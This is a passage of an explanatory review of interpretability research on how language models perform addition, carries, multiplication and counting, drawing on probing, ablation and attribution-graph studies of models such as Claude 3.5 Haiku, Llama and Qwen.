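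The effects on the answer were less consistent. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

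Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. This fits the calculation above, because five is well below ten, the widest range in which the last digit determines the answer.

These experiments cover a single sum. To see whether the same arrangement applies to other sums, the researchers examined the weights connecting features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most connections made sense given the features' operand plots. The researchers also found the same structure in a smaller, 18-layer research model. Weights only show which features can influence each other, so examining them gives weaker evidence than suppressing features on many different sums would.

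When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before and no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

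### Addition features in ordinary text

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at other texts in which the lookup feature for 6 + 9 was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements, with no plus signs. Each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that a measurement that started at minute 6 ended at minute 45. Another was a table in which costs rose by about $9,000 per row, and the feature was active where the cost rose from about $26,000 to about $35,000.

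The third example was the *Polymer* citation mentioned at the beginning. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers recognized from plain sums. These combined with two groups of features for journals, one for those founded around 1960 and one for those founded in a year ending in 0.

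Suppressing the lookup feature had little direct effect on the prediction, but it altered the sum features enough to change the predicted year. Swapping in the feature for 9 + 9 gives 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The citation is the strongest of the three examples because the researchers changed the feature and saw the prediction change. In the two tables, they only observed that the feature was active. Still, the range of contexts makes it unlikely that the model has stored a separate answer for each one. It seems to have memorized a small table of digit sums, which it can use wherever a text requires addition, including as one step of a longer calculation. Lindsey and colleagues do not settle how the model recognizes that it should add, or which numbers to add.

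### Three descriptions of the same units

Ameisen and colleagues consider their account broadly consistent with the two earlier ones. Their "add" and "sum" features resemble the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified as rules about operands and results. The last-digit pathway serves the same function as circles with short periods, and the rough-size pathway serves the same function as circles with long ones. Some important features don't fit on circles, though, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, because these numbers don't recur at regular intervals.

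All three descriptions can apply to one unit, such as the period-5 neuron in Llama 3.1 8B from the previous section. It responds to a particular pair of remainders, so we could call it a partial rule or an entry in a lookup table of remainders. It and the other neurons in its group also together represent a position on a circle, which makes it part of a rotation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons and features directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Transcoders are the trained replacements for MLP layers that supply the features in attribution graphs. They took three transcoders for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found 28 addition neurons, and selected the features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Most of these features closely matched an individual neuron. In the transcoder with the most selected features, 63 of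 87 did, and their operand plots had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the matching neurons.

Removing all 87 features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the 28 neurons did. Removing only the 63 close matches lowered it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider those features artifacts of incomplete training. That doesn't explain why removing all 87 lowered accuracy so much more than removing the 63 alone.

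These results support the view that different methods have found the same parts of Llama. They are less informative about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a different type of transcoder that lets one feature contribute to many later layers. In a preliminary check of two small models with this type of transcoder, the features that contributed most to later layers tended to be the least like any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that these contributions don't reflect the original model's computation. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights.

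The accounts also differ in how many units they require. A table with a separate entry for each pair of last digits needs 55 entries, even if 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 share one. The 28 neurons in Llama cover six periods and are too few to include one for every pair. Haiku may add differently from Llama, or the training of its transcoder, which rewards keeping few features active at once, may have divided a shared computation into separate entries. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

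### Telling the accounts apart

The models' ordinary mistakes don't show which account is right. GPT-J's tendency to be off by exactly 10 is consistent with a circle of period 10, but also with an estimate that is off by more than 5 or a missing rule about the range of the result.

Errors of exactly 100 are more informative. Numbers 100 apart, such as 14 and 114, share a position on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, though even a rough estimate of size would separate them. The answers that were 100 too high in their swaps from months to sums are therefore evidence for circles. But the researchers replaced only part of the activity, so the extra 100 could have come from the original sum.

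A better test would be to weaken the units that respond most strongly to 6 + 9, then measure accuracy on every pair of last digits. The accounts predict different patterns of damage:

| | 36 + 59 | 37 + 58 | 37 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup entry for 6 + 9 | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Partial rule for sums ending in 5 | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| Part of a circle of period 10 | Worse | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse |

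Researchers would have to measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer, because other units might compensate well enough to keep the answer correct. The partial-rules account is also the hardest to refute, because it allows many kinds of rules, including rules about particular pairs of digits, and so could fit almost any result.

Two findings by Feucht and colleagues bear on this question for Llama. As the circle account predicts, removing the two neurons with period 2 blurred the answers across questions about months, not just the answers to those with particular pairs of digits. When they kept the 28 addition neurons but removed all the others in the layer, most of the new errors came from sums in which both numbers were large. They think their selection missed some neurons with long periods, which would help to represent the rough size of the sum. Llama may therefore also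 compute size partly separately from the last digit, even if it uses circles for both.

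## Carries and multi-digit multiplication

A rough size and an exact last digit are enough to identify a two-digit sum. In longer sums, a model must also get the middle digits right, and those depend on carries. Adding 1 to one operand can change every digit of the answer, as in 445 + 554 = 999 and 445 + 555 = 1000. Column addition starts with the units, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. If it writes one digit per token, it must choose between 9 and 1 at the start, and the correct choice depends on the units column.

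You can usually tell whether a column receives a carry by looking one column to the right. If the two digits there add up to 10 or more, they produce a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, they don't, regardless of the columns further right. If they add up to 9, they produce a carry only when their own column receives one. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, but in some sums, such as 445 + 554, the digits in every column do.

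### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look exactly one column ahead and guess when that column adds up to 9. They gave sums of three-digit numbers to Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, and to Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three. The models answered immediately. The researchers made five sets of 100 sums, and the two single-digit models got the first digit right this often, in percent:

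| | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 |

The models almost never made mistakes when one column of lookahead was enough, but they got 14–29% of cases wrong when it wasn't. This is good evidence that carries from further away cause the errors.

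These results are weaker evidence that the models ignore the units column. A model that used only the fact that the tens add up to 9 would predict a carry equally often in the last two rows, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so some information about the units must affect the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues point out that while the models wrote the hundreds digit, probes could read the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. But guessing would succeed only 10% of the time, and the hundreds digit in these sums depends on whether the units column carries, not on the units digit itself.

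The team also calculated how often a model with this strategy would get the first digit right if it tossed a coin whenever the next column added up to 9. They got 97.4%, close to the 97.5% and 98.0% that Mistral and Gemma achieved with one solved example in the prompt. However, the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, although 9 is the most common. With random digits, the coin-tossing strategy would be right about 95% of the time, less often than either model.

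Adding more numbers can produce larger carries. With four numbers, a column that adds up to 28 passes on 2 or 3, depending on the carry it receives. The researchers calculated that the strategy would get 87.8% of first digits right with four numbers and 54.0% with eleven. Gemma got about 91% right and Mistral 81% with four numbers. With eight or more, the models did somewhat worse than predicted, and the researchers suspect that such long sums were rare in training.

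Llama-3 had no trouble with any of the five sets, because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. The researchers therefore gave it six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens. Its accuracy fell sharply on the last digit of the first token in sums such as 111382 + 111634, where a carry has to pass through a column to reach that digit. So Llama-3 can follow a carry through a column in a single forward pass, but much less reliably when the carry starts in digits it has yet to write. The study doesn't establish whether larger models look further ahead.

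### The carry as a continuous estimate

A model could be partly sensitive to distant columns if it estimated the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounded it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Shape of Addition* that Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit per token, does this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and told it to output only the answer. It got every digit right in 28.1% of the sums they set aside for testing.

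For each digit of the answer, they defined a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, before any carrying. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. For the thousands column, Φ is 0.999 in 445 + 554 and exactly 1 in 445 + 555. A model that computed carries from Φ would have to be accurate to a thousandth to tell these two cases apart.

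Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate equals Φ plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The probability of a wrong carry is then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They estimated σ at about 0.05. With that much noise, a carry is practically always right when Φ is 1.5, but wrong 16% of the time when Φ is 0.95 and 42% of the time when it is 0.99.

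Qwen's errors followed this pattern. They were most common when Φ was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the fifth digit of the answer, which the team studied most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly 1. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, though the formula fit their errors slightly less well.

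Probes on Qwen's last layer also suggest that the carry is the weak point. One probe read the last digit of the column sum and another read Φ. The answer digit calculated from these two readings was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the reading of Φ with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column-sum reading with its true value raised it only to 90.5%.

To test whether the model uses the estimate, they averaged the last-layer activity for a 4 written with a carry of 1 and for a 5 written with a carry of 2, then pushed the activity on individual sums from one average towards the other. This switched the digit, and sums with Φ near a whole number needed a smaller push. The result is hard to interpret because the model selects a digit in the last layer, so a push from a typical 4 towards a typical 5 should produce a 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry.

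The pattern of errors doesn't prove that the estimate is noisy, either, because a short lookahead could produce much the same errors. If a model read the next column exactly and assumed an average value for everything beyond it, its estimate of Φ for three random numbers would be off by a standard deviation of about 0.05, the same as the noise that Wen and colleagues inferred. But a short lookahead can't be the whole explanation, because with four or five numbers this model's error would rise only to about 0.06, while the noise inferred for Qwen rose to 0.12 and 0.25.

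### Carries in very long sums

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models and model setups, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer, with 100 sums of each length. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 can still work through a problem before they reply. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to code, which usually computed the sum with a short program but sometimes failed to use the program or copied the result incorrectly.

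Two kinds of mistake, close carries and misalignment, accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a "close carry" error, the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. Φ is near a whole number in both cases, so Wen and colleagues' account would predict errors there too. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma 3, which appear to read single digits, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so every token held three digits.

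Close carry errors seemed largely independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. It roughly matched where the first error occurred, though several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry. If p were 2%, a model would get 74% of these sums right. A score can therefore fall as sums get longer even if the model's method works equally well in every column.

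Problems that only appear to need a long chain of carries can be harder for a model than problems that do need one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of a model from three stages of its later training. The versions got 96.8–100% right when a carry passed through every column, but only 65.6–73.8% when the digits suggested a long chain that did not occur. These figures combine immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning. A model that had learned to predict a long chain whenever the digits suggested one would produce this pattern, and a test of only long chains would overestimate how well it carries.

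### The digits of a product

Writing the answer from right to left makes addition much easier, because each digit then depends on one column and a carry that the model can work out from what it has already read and written. Multiplication remains difficult in that order. To see why, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting with 0, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Each digit cₖ of the product follows from four equations:

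sₖ = sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = remainder of tₖ on division by 10

rₖ = tₖ / 10, rounded down

The carry into the first column is 0. For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Column k | Sum of products sₖ | Running sum tₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 408.

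Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products. From right to left, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them. The answer's fourth digit from the right, c₃, depends on the four products in its own column and on the carry from the six products to the right. Carries can also be much larger than in addition. For example, the fourth column from the right in 9999 × 9999 carries 35.

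The leftmost digits depend on even more digit products than the middle digits do, because carries from every column can affect them. But distant columns have little effect, and the rough size of the answer is often enough to determine the first digit. The last digit needs only one digit product. The middle digits have neither advantage, because they require several exact digit products and an exact carry.

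### A network that learns to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. Each network had two layers with four attention heads and learned from 80,800 examples. The researchers wrote all numbers with the lowest digit first.

With ordinary training on questions and answers, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. A network with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. The researchers trained another small network on examples with written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360, followed by the running total of 408. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100% of the test products right without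 writing any steps.

The researchers then compared the two small networks by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on the logits of each output digit. In the successful network, the middle output digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on, while some of these dependencies were missing in the other. Probes could also read the running sum tₖ much more accurately from the successful network.

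Its attention heads formed what the researchers describe as a tree, which stores pairs of digits and retrieves them later. For example, c₂ depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and the carry. At the b₀ position, heads in the first layer attend to a₂ and b₀. At the b₂ position, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. The results stay in the residual stream at those positions. Just before the network outputs c₂, heads in the second layer attend to the same positions and retrieve them. Other positions supply the pairs that determine the carry.

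This explains how the network gathers the right digits better than it explains how it multiplies them. The output of a first-layer head is a weighted sum of the vectors for two digits, which identifies the pair but isn't yet their product. The tree also describes attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, and the researchers didn't remove its branches to see which answers would change. They found that the successful network represents digits with Fourier features, which the unsuccessful network lacks.

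During ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits, c₀ and c₁, and the highest, c₇, almost immediately. It learned c₂ later but never learned the middle digits, c₃ to c₆, even when they were the only remaining source of error and training was adjusting the network only to improve them.

Bai and colleagues concluded that training had settled on a solution without the necessary links between distant digits. To test this, they gave the network an extra training signal. At every output digit, a simple linear readout from two second-layer heads had to predict the running sum:

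total loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted tₖ − true tₖ)²

The extra signal has weight λ. With this signal, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It again learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with c₅ last.

The experiment shows that a two-layer transformer is large enough for the task and that ordinary training failed to find a solution. It is less clear that distance was the obstacle. The running sum pushes the network to combine distant digits, but it also provides an intermediate result, which would make many hard problems easier to learn. Ordinary training also does not always fail. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on the same task after fine-tuning.

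### Multiplication on a grid

One way to separate the two explanations is to place the digits that must be combined next to each other. Wei (2026) did something close to this with binary numbers in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. He argues that multiplication only seems to require links between distant digits because researchers write the numbers in a row.

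Wei arranged the products in a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so all products with the same i + j arrive in the same row of the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. This follows the four equations above, with 2 in place of 10. Each cell's update depends only on information from its immediate neighbours.

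A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. By applying the rule repeatedly, it then correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long. Wei tested 50 to 200 pairs at each length.

This is a much stronger demonstration of general multiplication than Bai and colleagues' network, which was given only four-digit numbers. But Wei's network also had much less to learn, because it only had to move values and carry. The grid already contained every product in its proper place, so the network didn't have to find the right pairs, as the attention tree does. Its training also supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step, which is more help than the running sum provides.

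Five other networks that Wei trained on the same grid, including three versions of a transformer, further complicate his argument. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly, but when they had to apply the step repeatedly, they failed on numbers longer than those in training. Wei concludes that the layout and the type of network have to suit each other. The comparison doesn't show whether the grid would have helped Bai and colleagues' transformer, which works out each digit in one forward pass.

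The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei shows that multiplication does not inherently require combining distant digits at once, since many small local steps can replace that operation. A language model that answers immediately cannot use this method, because it receives the digits in a row and has a fixed number of layers. Bai and colleagues describe a real difficulty for such models, and Wei accepts that it is observable there.

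### Long multiplication in recent models

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that the memory a model needs to multiply grows with the square of the number of digits if it answers directly, but stays almost constant if it writes out steps that break the problem into single-digit products, multiplications by 10 and additions. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) suggests that recent models favour a method of this kind. Given the opening lines of different methods, they more readily continued those that split a number into parts, as in 12 × 30 + 12 × 4, than those that worked in columns.

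Models can also learn to write out the steps when few of their training examples include them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models saw the full procedure in 10% or 25% of their multiplication examples. They got almost nothing right after ordinary training, but reached 100% accuracy after reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even models such as GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication. That is no longer true of the best models, even when they write no steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 recent models 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. Accuracy, in percent, included the following:

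| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6%. They also had less control over GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, because they couldn't write the start of these models' answers to keep them from reasoning first. Even the lowest score is far above the 1% that Bai and colleagues' network reached with ordinary training.

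These models are unlikely to have stored the answers, because there are far too many pairs of four-digit numbers. But we can't tell from their scores whether they gather pairs of digits, as Bai and colleagues' successful network does, or use some other method.

Models used to need a lot of written reasoning to multiply larger numbers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning did very poorly, while those that did better used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

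An informal test called *LLM Mental Math* includes seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their answers right. In an earlier run, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, average accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problem to zero on the hardest. The zero is unreliable because the earlier program had rounded the expected answer to the hardest problem, so it could have marked an exact answer wrong. The June update corrected the expected answer.

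## Counting letters, tokens and list items

Counting requires no arithmetic beyond adding 1, yet models that can multiply four-digit numbers still make mistakes when they count. In benchmarks, "counting" refers to three different tasks. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires information about spelling, which the model's input doesn't contain. Counting how often "apple" occurs in "apple apple apple" requires a running total of identical tokens. Counting the entries in "apple, banana, cherry" requires treating different words as items of the same kind.

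A model can succeed at one counting task and fail at a similar one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a list of ten apples, and it correctly answered 10. When "banana" replaced the fifth word, the model still answered that there were 10 apples. It may therefore have been counting items rather than apples in the first list.

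### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Nothing in the input indicates that "berry" contains two r's. The model can only have learned this in training, for example from texts that spell words out. To count the r's in "strawberry", it must recover the number in each token (1, 0 and 2), add them up, and bring the total to the position where it writes the answer.

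Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", which the models had to answer in one forward pass. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would succeed a third of the time, and most models did little better. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Versions with extra training to follow instructions got about 40% right.

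Linear probes did much better. In Qwen2.5-3B, they predicted how many times a letter occurs in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, they predicted the total for the whole word with over 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was below 80%. The test words did not appear in the probes' training data, so the models must have learned a good deal about spelling.

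Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress the correct count. Their main evidence is a logit lens measurement in Qwen2.5-3B, where the last two layers widened the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and that of the right one by about 21 percentage points. But this average covers only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up more probable than the right one. A model that guessed without using the spelling would show the same widening once its late layers settled on a number.

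The study's probes show that much of the spelling is present in the model, but activation patching gave only limited evidence of suppression. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed against the right answer, though the researchers found no heads that specialize in carrying information about letters.

Writing out the letters one by one avoids much of the problem, because each letter can then be its own token. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two studies that found explicit reasoning, rather than larger models or fine-tuning, to be the reliable way to make models count letters correctly.

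### Repeats of a token

Every "apple" in Venkatesh's lists is one token, so spelling plays no part. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B immediately answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

Probes at the last token nevertheless predicted the number of apples almost perfectly in most layers of both models. This result is hard to interpret because it rests on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples. Each extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have relied on prompt length.

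Venkatesh then intervened on the late MLP layers that seemed to write the wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the suspect layer to zero never corrected a mistake, and it turned the right answer for eight apples into 7. The results for Llama-3.2-3B depended on the kind of ablation:

| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the layer set to its average on lists of different words | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
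| Answer with the layer set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

With the average, every answer was within 1 of the correct count, so at least a rough count must reach the output when this layer doesn't interfere. This is better evidence than the probes provide, though it comes from six prompts.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested six larger open models (20 to 120 billion parameters) on sequences of identical items. In early layers, a probe at the end of the prompt recovered the exact count 69–96% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

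The later layers could represent the count in a form that the probe can't read, so the fall doesn't by itself explain wrong answers. When Dai and Fan changed the activity along the probe's direction at the last position, the answer almost never changed, so the models were evidently not using the copy of the count that the probe reads there.

Two other interventions did change the answers. In three of the six models, shifting the count at every item's position from the middle layers onwards moved the answer in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. The researchers also replaced the activity at the last 8 to 12 items with activity from a sequence of a different length. In 26 of 51 cases across three models, the model then continued exactly from the other sequence's count. The items themselves therefore seem to carry a running count that the model uses. In *Understanding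 Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) also found counts at individual tokens that they could transfer between contexts.

A count could also fail to reach the output even if no layer overwrites it. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues trace errors in single-digit counting to the geometry of the final conversion into logits (*The Unembedding Bottleneck*).

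### Kinds of mistake in lists

If all models failed to count lists for the same reason, they should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for just the number. They found three main patterns:

| Pattern | Models | Accuracy on lists of common words (%) |
|---|---|---|
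| Nearby even numbers for odd lengths | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Gemma 2 27B | 38–70 |
| A few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 | OLMo 2 32B | 30 |
| Answers that are too low | Llama 3.1 70B | 43 |

The seventh model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 86% right and had only a weak bias toward even numbers. The categories also overlap, since 95% of OLMo's mistakes were also too low. Models from the same family don't always fit the same category. Gemma 2 9B gave the same middling number for many of the longer lists, rather than mostly even numbers.

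The preference for even numbers can be extreme. Qwen2.5-32B got all the ten-item lists in one set right but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. This model's score on a counting benchmark would depend heavily on which list lengths the benchmark included.

Tokenization doesn't explain these errors. Every model did 7 to 24 percentage points better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The random strings may have been easier to tell apart.

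When the models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases. As in Venkatesh's study, longer lists also made longer prompts, which could have helped the probes. The researchers then tried to correct the mistakes by multiplying the output of a late MLP layer by −0.5. This fixed 20–25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. Even in Qwen, it corrected 84 answers overall but spoiled 182.

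### How written steps help

When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three models to write out the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to 97–100%. Without that instruction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers still skewed toward even numbers, even though it had learned to reason in writing.

With identical items, a written list is less useful because nothing connects the 17th "apple" on it to the 17th in the prompt. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, solved this by dividing the prompt into groups with vertical bars and asking the model to write a count for each group. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

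| | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars, answer only | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| No bars, written steps | 45 | 26 | 60 |
| Bars, answer only | 20 | 11 | 79 |
| Bars, written steps | 95 | 86 | 91 |

Qwen and GPT-4o needed both the bars and the written steps, while Gemini gained a lot from either. Most of the remaining mistakes were in the group counts. Once GPT-4o had written the counts, it always added them correctly.

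In Qwen2.5-7B, the running count restarts after each bar separating the groups, so the end of each group holds that group's size. Attention heads then copy that size to the place where the model writes the group's count. Removing the activity at the last item and comma of a group made the model much less likely to write the right number.

They also swapped the model's internal activity between two written answers. If one answer had group counts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other had 5, 6 and 3 (total 14), swapping the activity at the second count moved the totals towards 21 and 12, even though the written numbers stayed the same. The final addition therefore depends on the internal activity at those positions as well as on the text.

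The restarting count may also explain why bars without written steps made Qwen and GPT-4o count less accurately. On lists of 11 to 30 items in this format, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers equaled the size of the largest group.

Written steps also help when the items are scattered through a long text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, or pairs of closely related models, with and without reasoning on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with 1 to 20 short records hidden in them. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all lengths and counts.

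When Qwen3-8B answers without reasoning, certain attention heads attend from the answer position to all the records at once. Ablating them changed the count by an average of 54.5% of its true value, compared with 4.0% for random heads. When the model reasons, it lists the records, and some heads attend mainly to the next one to list. Small risks of error add up, as with close carries in long sums. If each retrieval independently failed 2% of the time, the model would count five records correctly 90% of the time, but twenty only 67% of the time. Longer passages could make each retrieval less reliable, which would explain why reasoning models also did worse on them.

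### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan also measured how far 205 models can count identical items without tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Models made only isolated mistakes below their capacity, and their accuracy collapsed within a narrow range above it.

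The separator made a large difference. One frontier model counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§). Reasoning generally didn't help. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without it, and the median change in capacity was zero, although some models gained or lost a lot. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can't tie a written note such as "17 so far" to a particular item when all the items look the same. This fits the other results, since vertical bars and distinct items both give the model landmarks. These capacities are therefore a poor guide to how well frontier models count letters or ordinary lists.

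### Counting that works

Models count better in some tasks where the answer isn't a number. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025). The model adapted to every width they tested, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

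In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. It gets there in three stages:

- **Counting the characters:** Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.
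- **Finding the space left:** Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give a precise estimate.
- **Checking the next word:** Late in the network, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to write.

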